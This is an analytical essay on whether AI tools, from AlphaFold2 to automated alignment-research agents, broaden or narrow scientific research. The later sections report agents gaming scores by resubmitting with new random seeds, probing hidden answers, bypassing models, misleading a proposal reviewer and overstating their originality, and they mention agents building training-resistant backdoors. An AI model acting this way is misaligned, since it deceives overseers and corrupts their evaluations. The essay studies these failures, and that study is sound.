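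One of these papers came from the laboratory of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Pauli's team knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of a sperm protein called Tmem81, whose role in reproduction nobody knew. This led the team to guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg, and further experiments supported the guess.

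Interest in the unsolved proteins was already growing slightly before 2021, but Hill and Stein still found a clear increase after adjusting for that trend. The increase started from a low base, since the solved proteins had about ten times as many papers each.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift towards unsolved proteins in drug research, where they counted published tests of whether a candidate drug binds to a given protein. The estimate is noisy because only 1% of the proteins had any recorded test and companies keep many of their tests private. If the result holds, the reason may be that researchers have to learn what a protein does before they can tell whether a drug should target it.

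Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar shift with different data. Among papers that probably used structural knowledge, they measured the share that dealt with genes whose proteins had no experimental structure. That share had been falling for years, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. A comparison with papers that didn't use structural knowledge gave almost the same figure, 5.2 points. Research on neglected human genes also stopped falling further behind.

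### People who make structures mostly went deeper

Hill and Stein found that the number of new experimental protein structures barely changed after laboratories could download AlphaFold2's predictions. Over 60% of the structures submitted near the end of their data came from measurements made after AlphaFold2's release. Laboratories used the predictions to speed up their experiments. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. For proteins without a similar relative, more than half of the structures solved this way with a reported starting point now begin from an AlphaFold prediction.

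Sun and colleagues asked whether the proteins in these experiments had become more novel. They grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70% alike, and called a structure novel if nobody had worked on its group more than a year earlier. The share of new structures that were novel had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold2, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change came mainly from papers that cited AlphaFold2 and from proteins whose predicted structures were reliable.

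The 4.4-point estimate assumes that the share would have kept falling in a straight line. Sun and colleagues also can't fully rule out the influence of laboratories returning to work after the pandemic, but that doesn't easily explain why the change was concentrated among AlphaFold2's users.

*AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab report by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45–49% more structures than other structural biologists, and that their structures were more novel. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson present this as an association, because well-funded or ambitious researchers may adopt new tools sooner. The flat total in Hill and Stein's data can't show whether AlphaFold2 caused the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute about a fifth of new structures in 2024 to papers citing AlphaFold2. Even if the tool had caused the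 whole increase among its users, the total would have risen by only about 7%, which is easy to miss.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score to every amino acid it places, and Mohnen and Gans used these scores to measure each protein's coverage, meaning the share of it that AlphaFold2 predicts with reasonable confidence. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared those with high and low coverage before and after AlphaFold2's release. They allowed trends to differ by protein length, family and medical importance.

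The number of new structures rose by 41% for a fully covered protein relative to a protein with no coverage. The number of follow-up structures, meaning further structures of a protein that already had one, rose by 64%. Few proteins have no coverage, so comparing the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter is more realistic. In that comparison, new structures rose by 14% and follow-up structures by 21%.

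First structures didn't rise. The estimate is a fall of 31%, but Mohnen and Gans treat it with caution because they found a similar fall when they pretended that AlphaFold2 had come out in 2016. The location of the first structures is more informative. Before AlphaFold2, an unsolved protein had about a 0.2% chance each year of getting its first structure. Full coverage changed that chance by roughly

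0.4 − 0.4D percentage points

D is a protein's distance from its nearest solved relative on a tree of similar sequences. Good predictions made a first structure more likely for proteins close to a solved relative, but less likely for those with D above 1, which include most unsolved proteins.

The kinds of structure changed too. Structures showing a known protein in a new shape became 41% more common, and those showing it bound to a biologically important molecule became 22% more common. First structures from a family of similar sequences fell by 49%, and structures with a new fold fell by 62%.

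### Substitution, complementarity and the data loop

Mohnen and Gans explain this pattern with two forces, substitution and complementarity. Substitution means that a prediction makes some experiments less valuable because it already supplies part of the information they would have produced. Complementarity means that a prediction makes some experiments cheaper because researchers can use it as a starting point. An experiment becomes more attractive if its cost falls by more than its value does.

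Suppose a laboratory is considering two experiments. Before AlphaFold2, each would have cost 80 and yielded a result worth 100. The first would find the basic shape of an unsolved protein. AlphaFold2 has already predicted that shape, so the result is now worth only 50, while the cost falls to 70. The laboratory would lose 20 by running it. The second would show how a drug binds to the protein. AlphaFold2 doesn't predict this, so the result is still worth 95, and having the basic shape in advance cuts the cost to 50. The laboratory would now gain 45 from this experiment instead of 20.

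Both effects can grow stronger with distance from solved proteins. A prediction helps more where biologists had nothing to start from, but it also removes more of the reason to work there. Mohnen and Gans's results suggest that for first structures, the second effect outweighs the first in remote areas.

They also warn of a feedback loop, because later AI systems will be trained on the experiments that laboratories choose to run now, just as AlphaFold2 was trained on about 170,000 experimental structures. The structure of a protein from an unexplored family may be very useful to those later systems, but the laboratory that produces it gets little of the benefit. If an experiment is worth τ to later systems and the laboratory captures a share θ of that value, the laboratory ignores the remaining (1 − θ)τ when choosing what to run. Laboratories could therefore produce more data than ever while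 adding less and less about the areas where AI systems are weakest.

Mohnen and Gans don't claim that this will make later systems worse. Those systems also need examples of proteins changing shape and binding to other molecules, and AlphaFold2 has led laboratories to produce more of these. Funders can also pay for breadth directly. From 2000 to 2017, the American Protein Structure Initiative chose targets from large families that had no known structure. Fewer than 3% of these targets led to a published structure, and each success cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000.

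### How the findings fit together

These studies sound more contradictory than they are, because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | What it compares | What counts as new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers about a protein's biology | Proteins with and without a structure | A protein with no structure | Up 15–40% |
| Sun and colleagues | New structures | The field before and after 2021 | No earlier structure with a 70% similar sequence | Long decline halted |
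| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | New structures | Researchers who did and didn't build on AlphaFold2 | A structure unlike known ones | More novel among users |
| Mohnen and Gans | New structures | Proteins with good and poor predictions | First structure of a protein or family, or an unseen fold | No rise in first structures; fewer new families and folds |

Hill and Stein found widening among people who use protein structures, while Mohnen and Gans studied people who determine them. Mohnen and Gans's 41% is a difference between two groups of proteins, so the total could have stayed flat. Their method removes anything that affected all proteins equally, so it couldn't detect whether AlphaFold2 made biologists everywhere a little more adventurous, which Sun and colleagues could.

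The studies also define "new" differently. Sun and colleagues would usually count a protein as novel if its sequence is 60% like that of a solved one. Mohnen and Gans group proteins that are at least 50% alike, so they would usually place the same protein in a family that biologists had already reached. Laboratories may well have moved on to unsolved proteins that resemble solved ones, which would raise novelty by Sun and colleagues' measure and lower it by Mohnen and Gans's.

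The two studies' results for proteins with reliable predictions are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues found that the decline in novelty halted mainly among these proteins, while Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures for them. Part of the reason may be that Mohnen and Gans followed only well-documented proteins known before 2017, whereas Sun and colleagues also counted structures of newly discovered proteins.

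The evidence that AlphaFold2 widened the range of research is therefore strongest for scientists who use protein structures for other work. It is mixed for structural biologists, who seem to have reached more unsolved proteins but fewer unfamiliar kinds.

### Do AI users study a narrower range?

The best-known evidence that AI has narrowed the range of science comes from a much broader study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to March 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified 310,957 (0.75%), and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

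Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than papers that didn't use AI.

To measure that range, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar topics close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same field and found the centre of each group. The range, which they call knowledge extent, is the distance from the centre c to the furthest paper pᵢ:

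KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Hao and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per field. The AI papers covered a narrower range in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and they clustered more tightly around certain problems. The researchers also found that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority but was more common where data were plentiful, which fits the streetlight effect.

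The 4.63% is a difference between two equally large samples of papers, not a fall over time, though it is often taken to mean that science has shrunk. Adding a narrow group of papers to a field doesn't remove any of the others, so the field narrows only if the scientists who wrote the AI papers would otherwise have studied a wider range of topics. Papers that share a method may also look alike partly because their abstracts share its vocabulary. A group of papers that all used brain scanners would probably look narrow too.

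Other results in the same study are harder to dismiss. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without building on each other's work, and who sometimes duplicate it. Teams on AI papers also had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on non-AI papers. If newcomers bring new subjects, as they did with Landsat, having fewer of them could eventually reduce variety. But the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper.

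The career advantages are probably exaggerated because scientists choose whether to use AI. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Prolific scientists are also more likely to count as AI users. If a random 0.75% of papers used AI, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of having written at least one of them, compared with 7% for a scientist with ten papers.

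The study also provides little evidence about alignment research. It covers fields that use AI rather than develop it, so it leaves out computer science and mathematics, where most alignment papers belong. The most common AI methods in the papers it covers include older statistical techniques and the neural networks used to classify images. Only 27 of the study's 543 months fall after the release of ChatGPT, and almost none of the papers could have come from agents that run whole experiments.

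### Language models and originality

Two studies from late 2026 include computer science and cover more of the period in which scientists have used language models. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they measured how much the scientific terms in pairs of papers from the same field overlapped. In physics and mathematics, the average pair was as different in 2025 as in 2015.

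Most of the apparent increase in similarity among biology and medicine papers after 2022 came from standard passages on licences, data and authors' contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, the decline in variety largely disappeared. Computer science did narrow, at an almost constant rate from 2015, as researchers concentrated on deep learning and later generative AI. Because that trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021, a similar narrowing in alignment research would be weak evidence that AI agents had caused it.

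Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, reached a gloomier conclusion, that papers increasingly resemble recent work. They searched about 26,000 papers in eight fields for passages that closely resembled passages in other papers from the previous five years. They compared each paper with the same number of earlier ones, so the growth of the literature alone couldn't produce more matches. The average share of a paper's text that had a match rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. By then, a quarter of papers contained at least one match, and pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific point had become more than five times as common.

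Both studies can be right. Even in 2025, almost 99% of the text had no close match, so a rise in near-repetition would hardly change how different two randomly chosen papers are. Language models may have contributed to the repetition, but Doron-Arad and Mossel date its start to 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and don't claim to know the cause. A paper can also report a new result in familiar words.

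A smaller study, *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), found that after 2022 the novelty of abstracts changed differently depending on the main language of the authors' countries. An average for all of science could hide such differences.

### From one measurement to whole experiments

These studies measured how far research was from existing knowledge, not how likely it was to fail. AlphaFold2 made unfamiliar proteins less risky to study by giving biologists a good idea of what they would find, so a biologist could have moved to one without becoming more willing to risk failure.

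Agents also reduce the work in a different part of research than AlphaFold2 does. AlphaFold2 supplies a predicted structure for nearly every known protein, and people still have to do the experiments that follow. Alignment agents run the experiments but can't supply the results in advance. The closest parallel to Pauli's team might be a researcher who has an idea about deception and needs a model organism to test it on. If an agent can train one in a day, people who never had the time or skill to train their own can start from it. The protein evidence suggests that these users are the most likely to branch out into new topics.

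In alignment, substitution could have the opposite effect to the one Mohnen and Gans found. AlphaFold2 made remote proteins less rewarding to explore, but alignment agents mostly make incremental work less rewarding to do by hand, which would push researchers towards questions that agents can't yet answer.

Whether agents also pull people back depends on where they help most. Sun and colleagues offer a simple way to think about this. For a project at distance z from existing knowledge, they divide the researcher's perceived chance of success with the tool by the chance without it:

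r(z) = h_post(z) / h_pre(z)

An AI tool draws researchers toward the projects whose chance of success it multiplies the most. Suppose agents raise the chance of success from 50% to 75% for a project close to existing work, multiplying it by 1.5. If they raise it from 2% to 4% for a distant project, they double it, and the distant project becomes relatively more attractive. If they raise it only to 2.5%, they multiply it by 1.25, and the familiar project gains more. Agents currently seem to help most on problems with good benchmarks, which suggests that the second case is more common in alignment.

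Researchers also have to know when to trust the tool. Biologists moved towards new proteins mainly where AlphaFold2's predictions had high confidence scores. Those scores are informative, although Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10% of the amino acids with very high scores are noticeably out of position. An alignment agent's report has no comparable score, so researchers have less reason to rely on it when exploring unfamiliar areas.

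Competition might matter more as agents improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which automating more research tasks can at first lead companies to combine more distant ideas. Past a certain point, the effect can reverse, because rivals also innovate faster and a radical invention earns money for less time before something replaces it. Alignment researchers seldom profit from a monopoly, but a slow, ambitious project can lose its value in a similar way if new AI models make its results outdated before it is finished.

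The data loop also has a parallel in alignment research, since agents that start by reading the literature and a leaderboard will know most about the problems that people and earlier agents have already studied. Such effects can take years to show. In Mohnen and Gans's data, the increase in follow-up structures became statistically clear only in 2023, two years after AlphaFold2's release, and was still growing in 2025. Alignment experiments are much faster than protein experiments, but researchers began using agents to run them so recently that published papers may not yet show which way the field is moving.

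## What automated alignment researchers have chosen to try

Automated alignment researchers leave a record of every method they try, so people can study their choices without waiting for published papers. Two teams that included Anthropic researchers have analysed such records from hundreds of hours of alignment experiments. Both times, people chose the problem and the scoring metric, so the records show only which methods the agents picked. These records are still the most direct evidence on whether cheap experiments lead to more speculative bets.

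### Nine agents and one problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong generalisation. The weak and strong models were both small, so a training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered, a score on which 1 means a method closes the whole gap.

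Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, including computing power. The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods and have their results scored as often as they liked.

Wen and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, with a team of nine agents in each. In one version, every agent got a different and deliberately vague research direction, and in the other, the agents got no directions. Claude then sorted their ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. To see how widely the agents had spread out, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy

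H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i at a given moment. Nine agents in nine different families give about 3.2 bits. If eight of them move to the same family, the figure drops to 0.5, and if all nine do, it drops to zero.

Agents given no research directions soon converged on a few families of methods, including self-training. Those given directions kept trying a wider range of methods, and their scores rose faster and ended higher. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

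The directions may have worked partly because they were vague. While building the system, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to try, and the scores were much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few families, again including self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The agents also did better without a fixed sequence of steps. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, they tested it with a small, quick experiment before starting a full training run. That is a good way to pursue speculative ideas, and it resembles how venture capitalists use a small first round of funding. But these observations come from development runs, and the researchers haven't confirmed them at full scale.

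The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. Five of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe scored between 0.62 and 0.93. They call one of these, which scored 0.75, "alien", meaning that people might not have thought of it. It measures how well each of the weak model's labels fits the similarities that the strong model finds among examples, then trains only on the half that fits best.

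These successes don't show how often long shots work, because Wen and colleagues don't report how many unpromising directions failed. Some of the ideas may also have been better bets than the researchers thought. Finding such ideas would be a separate benefit of cheap experiments, since a field that misjudges its odds will neglect some good ideas.

So far, the gains have been hard to carry over to larger models. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. They suspect that the one way they tried of eliciting the larger model's preferences worked badly. The agents' best method did work on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents hadn't used to develop it, while a second method worked only on mathematics.

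The agents also invented unwanted shortcuts. When the task was to predict whether code was correct, they wrote tests and ran the code, which bypassed both models. They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones.

### 1,601 methods for ten known failures

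In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, teams of five agents proposed 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. They tested each method by training a small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers they hired. The $4 covers only language model use, not the graphics processor, whereas the $22 an hour in the April experiment covered both. At $4 an hour, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, and a team typically produced about 150 scored methods. A hired researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea would have cost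 $1,200.

Cheap attempts can still add up to an expensive project. If the two people in the April experiment each worked seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $17,000, nearly as much as the agents. But the agents could test more ideas for the money.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

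Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and use the scores to improve them. The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better, with more time, resources and incentive. The experiment does show that a long search outperforms a single idea from an experienced person when both aim at a known score.

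The search was also narrow. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimisation about halfway through because it had started to score better.

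The human researchers' ideas were as conventional as the agents'. AI judges searched the earlier literature and rated the novelty of each idea from 1 to 100. For sycophancy, the agents' winning methods scored 39 and the human ideas scored 36. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. For deception, the best agent method and the best human idea both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without it.

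Chen and colleagues then required novelty in two more runs, where the agents could train a model only if an AI judge rated the proposal above 60 for surprise. The agents could resubmit as often as they liked. The winners' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Benchmark scores rose for sycophancy and stayed about the same for power seeking.

Another AI model audited the trained models in long, adversarial conversations. The novel method for reducing power seeking produced a much safer model than the ordinary method did, but the novel method for reducing sycophancy did worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training at all. There was only one run for each failure, too few to tell whether novelty helps. The agents may also have learned to write proposals that sound surprising to a judge. Still, one extra rule was enough to move them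 away from their usual methods without lowering their benchmark scores.

A monitor reviewed the runs and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, an agent made training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approves proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none was the final method for any failure. The monitor was an AI model, so the true rate could be higher.

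### Does it help to give agents directions?

In April, giving agents different directions led to a wider search and higher scores. But in August, 30 runs given a detailed human idea to start from did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas.

They also tested variety directly on jailbreaks, using seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents shared one idea, and seven whose agents each had a different one. The teams with five ideas started with a wider range of methods, with 1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5 for the teams that shared an idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, the entropy of a team with 92% of its methods in one family and the rest in another. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though that could be chance.

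The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | One, where the best known method scored 0.23 | Ten, with an established literature |
| Guidance | A vague direction for each agent | A detailed human idea |
| Starting material | Code for earlier methods | A shared survey of the literature |
| Teams | One with directions, one without | 30 runs with an idea, 30 without |
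| Effect of guidance | Wider search and higher scores | No clear gain |

How specific the guidance is probably matters most. A vague direction lets an agent look for a version that works, while a detailed idea may be wrong in its details. The August agents were also explicitly allowed to drop the human idea for anything that clearly did better, and evidently did so. Detailed ideas also did badly in the April team's own development runs, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

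How much agents lose by all trying the same method also depends on what people already know about the problem. If the literature contains a good method, agents that all start from it lose little by ignoring the alternatives. In Weitzman's search model, when every project has the same prize, the searcher should test the projects most likely to succeed first. Nobody knew of a good method for weak-to-strong generalisation, so crowding into self-training was a bigger mistake there.

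The August study also found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they scored. This is weak evidence that variety is useless, because the study compares the range of methods over the course of each run with the best score so far, which can never fall, whatever the agents are doing. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, and in most runs they had not yet settled on a single mechanism by then. That could fit either a useful early period of exploration or a search that picks the easy gains first.

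Sharing results may both narrow the agents' search and improve it. When the August team stopped its agents from seeing one another's results on sycophancy, their best score fell from 23% to 17% of the possible improvement. The best score was also about nine points lower without a literature survey than with one. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than these differences, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a lab that isolates its agents to get more variety may get lower scores.

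Neither study tested vague directions on problems with a strong literature, and neither repeated the April comparison enough times to rule out luck. For now, the April result is a good reason to spread agents out on problems nobody knows how to solve, but the August result is a better guide to problems with well-known partial solutions.

### Running the same search twice

Running the same search again may not add variety. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, repeated two of its automated runs and got much the same ideas as before. In each run, a handful of Claude agents worked on a task for several hours, posted their results to a leaderboard and read one another's work.

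In the first task, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training of the model. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests, used these to improve their methods and eventually solved the problem. When Arcadia repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new team also noticed that the score had stopped being useful, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

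Arcadia's researchers considered this by far their most successful run. They think the agents did better research because the agents could no longer improve the score. This is encouraging for people who want agents to work on vaguer problems, although the researchers judged the quality of the work themselves.

The second task had no clear measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence that the AI safety community was adopting Claude's opinions and write a blog post arguing that this was happening. An AI judge scored their drafts. The agents soon decided that the scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher one. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to return to real research, but they kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

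A rerun with a different Claude model and more time turned out similarly. The agents in both runs found the same unusual piece of evidence, though nobody had suggested it to them. They noticed that a widely used package for testing AI models had a Claude model written into one of its tests, and they calculated how much of the package's code Claude had contributed.

Two tasks are a small sample, and asking agents to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged them to game the task. But the coincidence shows that an idea that seems unusual can be common among these agents. A second run that mostly repeats the first therefore adds little to the chance that a speculative idea will succeed.

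### When agents have to choose the question

Agents need more help when nobody has set a measure of success. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta by asking an agent to create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent had to decide what to measure, find source material, write the tasks and work out how to score them. A good benchmark had to be valid but hard, so lower model scores were better.

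The researchers varied how much direction a person gave before the work began. In one case, the person asked for a benchmark on whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's objection. Three of the models that attempted the resulting benchmarks scored as follows:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own topic) | 90 | 80 | 98 |
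| One sentence | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 39 | 66 |

Muse Spark, a Meta model, also created the benchmarks, while the other two models had no part in this. One sentence of direction helped little or not at all on two of the three models, but detailed direction made the benchmark much harder. People could also rescue a stalled run. In another case, three practical instructions given halfway through lowered Muse Spark's score to 64, compared with 88 when the agent continued alone.

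Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with what to build. Their evidence is suggestive. The version without direction was a single run on a different topic, and the detailed instructions came with a set of selected sources, which may account for some of the benefit. On a second topic, whether AI assistants avoid proposing ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84.

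In the August study, by contrast, detailed human ideas didn't help, but people had chosen the failures and benchmarks before the agents started, and the ideas only concerned how to raise a known score. Li and colleagues asked the agent to decide what was worth measuring. Detailed human advice seems much more useful when that decision still has to be made, as it does for many speculative ideas in alignment.

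Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether agents can come up with a new idea when explicitly asked for one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to try to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent paper neither model had seen.

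GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of those gains, adjusted for the extra training time its method needed, and seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better result by chance, and both overstated how original their work was in their write-ups.

Owen and Bye's test is hard because it compares the agents with a paper that had succeeded. Most people given the same resources would probably not have matched it either. Newer models that seemed to remember the paper also failed to match its results, so carrying out a new idea may be as much of an obstacle as thinking of one.

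Epoch AI also tried models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models.

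A second round of tests in November included two newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent with that preference would be a poor judge of which speculative bets to drop. The tests covered one organisation's work, which isn't alignment research, but planning a research project is much the same in both.

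### Conservative by default or by instruction?

Agents seem to be conventional by default. They start from what the literature favours, and they reuse earlier ideas even when someone asks for a new technique. They can also keep trying for a lucky score after being told not to. One programmer asked Claude to redraw images as polygons and told it that only a hidden test set counted. Its last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds, though the programmer had also told it to make 20 submissions, and it may just have been filling that quota.

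The agents in the August study were no more conventional than experienced people working on the same problem, but the people varied more as a group. Thirty researchers bring different training and favourite theories, while five copies of one model share nearly everything, and a leaderboard gives all five the same reason to copy whichever approach is ahead. A company that replaces a varied group of researchers with many copies of one agent could therefore narrow its research even if no single choice became more cautious.

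Instructions also explain much of the caution, including instructions that weren't meant to affect it. In the August study, reinforcement learning was rare because no method could train for more than about half an hour. The score was a geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third got zero, while one that closed 20% on all three got 20%. This protects against narrow fixes, but it can also give a zero to a bold idea that solves only part of a problem.

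The agents quickly changed their methods when the rules changed. In a test on sycophancy, a team limited to ordinary supervised training closed at most 6% of the gap. When the researchers allowed one additional technique, 84% of the methods that passed the capability checks used it, and the best result rose to 19%. With no such limits, the best result was 26%.

People may also allow less freedom as the work becomes more important. When the same researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they let it create training data but not propose new training methods, to keep the tests cheap and fast. This gave it no chance to try anything very unusual. The resulting model still scored 65% on the safety audit, close to the released model's 72%.

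The evidence suggests that agents default to conservative ideas, but that this is fairly easy to change. A rule that applied to every proposal produced more novel methods, and giving each agent a separate, vague direction kept the April team's agents exploring different approaches. A detailed suggestion that agents could drop had almost no lasting effect. A team that wants speculative ideas from its agents probably has to require them. Its researchers also have to accept that many of these ideas will score badly, and their willingness to do so may depend on what they are rewarded for.

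### Where the saved hours went

None of these studies recorded what researchers did with the time agents saved them, so the hope that people would move to vaguer and riskier work remains untested. There are only hints, and most suggest that the time went to building tests and checking results. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tasks hard to cheat on and then fixing the loopholes the agents found. Owen and Bye had to check every result because the agents' reports were misleading. Arcadia's researchers interviewed agents during their runs and searched the logs for signs that they had stopped doing real research.

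The April team's next project is another small hint. Wen and Kirchner had argued that agents would free people to work on the bets that most need human judgement. Four months later, they co-wrote the August study, which again gave agents problems with a clear score. That is a natural next step for people who study automation, and it is little evidence of how their colleagues spend their time. A better test would be to follow researchers who use agents without studying them, and compare the projects they took on before and after they started using agents.

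## Whether checking and computing power limit the number of long shots

Somebody has to check a positive result before anyone can rely on it, and most positive results from long shots are false. Agents have made running a trial much easier than checking its result, so checking could limit how many long shots are worth trying.

Suppose an incremental idea has a 50% chance of working, a long shot has a 2% chance, and a test passes 80% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 incremental ideas, 400 work and pass, and 25 pass by mistake, so 94% of the positive results are correct. Out of 1,000 long shots, 16 work and pass, and 49 pass by mistake, so 25% of the positive results are correct.

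One true discovery therefore takes an average of 2.5 trials and 1.06 checks if the ideas are incremental, but 62.5 trials and 4.06 checks if they are long shots. If each check costs $3,000, the totals are:

| Cost of a trial | One true incremental idea | One true long shot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $18,200 | $387,200 | 21 |
| $200 | $3,700 | $24,700 | 6.7 |
| Free | $3,200 | $12,200 | 3.8 |

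When the price of a trial falls from $6,000 to $200, the cost of finding a true long shot falls by 94%, compared with 80% for a true incremental idea. But even if trials were free, finding a true long shot would still cost 3.8 times as much as finding a true incremental idea, because people have to check three false long-shot results for every true one.

That may be worth accepting. If a true long shot is worth ten times as much as a true incremental idea, as with projects A and B in the earlier example, long shots are the better value once a trial costs less than $525. At that ratio, they are also the better choice if checkers' time is the only constraint. A team that can check 100 results a year would confirm about 94 incremental ideas or 25 long shots, and those long shots would be worth as much as 250 incremental ideas.

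The result depends heavily on how often the test passes bad ideas. If it passed 20% of them instead of 5%, only 7.5% of the positive results from long shots would be true. With free trials, a true long shot would then cost 10.6 times as much as a true incremental idea, which is more than a tenfold prize would justify. If the test passed only 1% of bad ideas, a true long shot would cost 1.6 times as much. Agents can raise the rate without anyone noticing. An agent that resubmits a useless idea 14 times with different random seeds has about a 51% chance of passing at least once, even if the test passes only 5% of bad ideas. Resubmission was the most common kind of cheating in the August study of automated alignment researchers.

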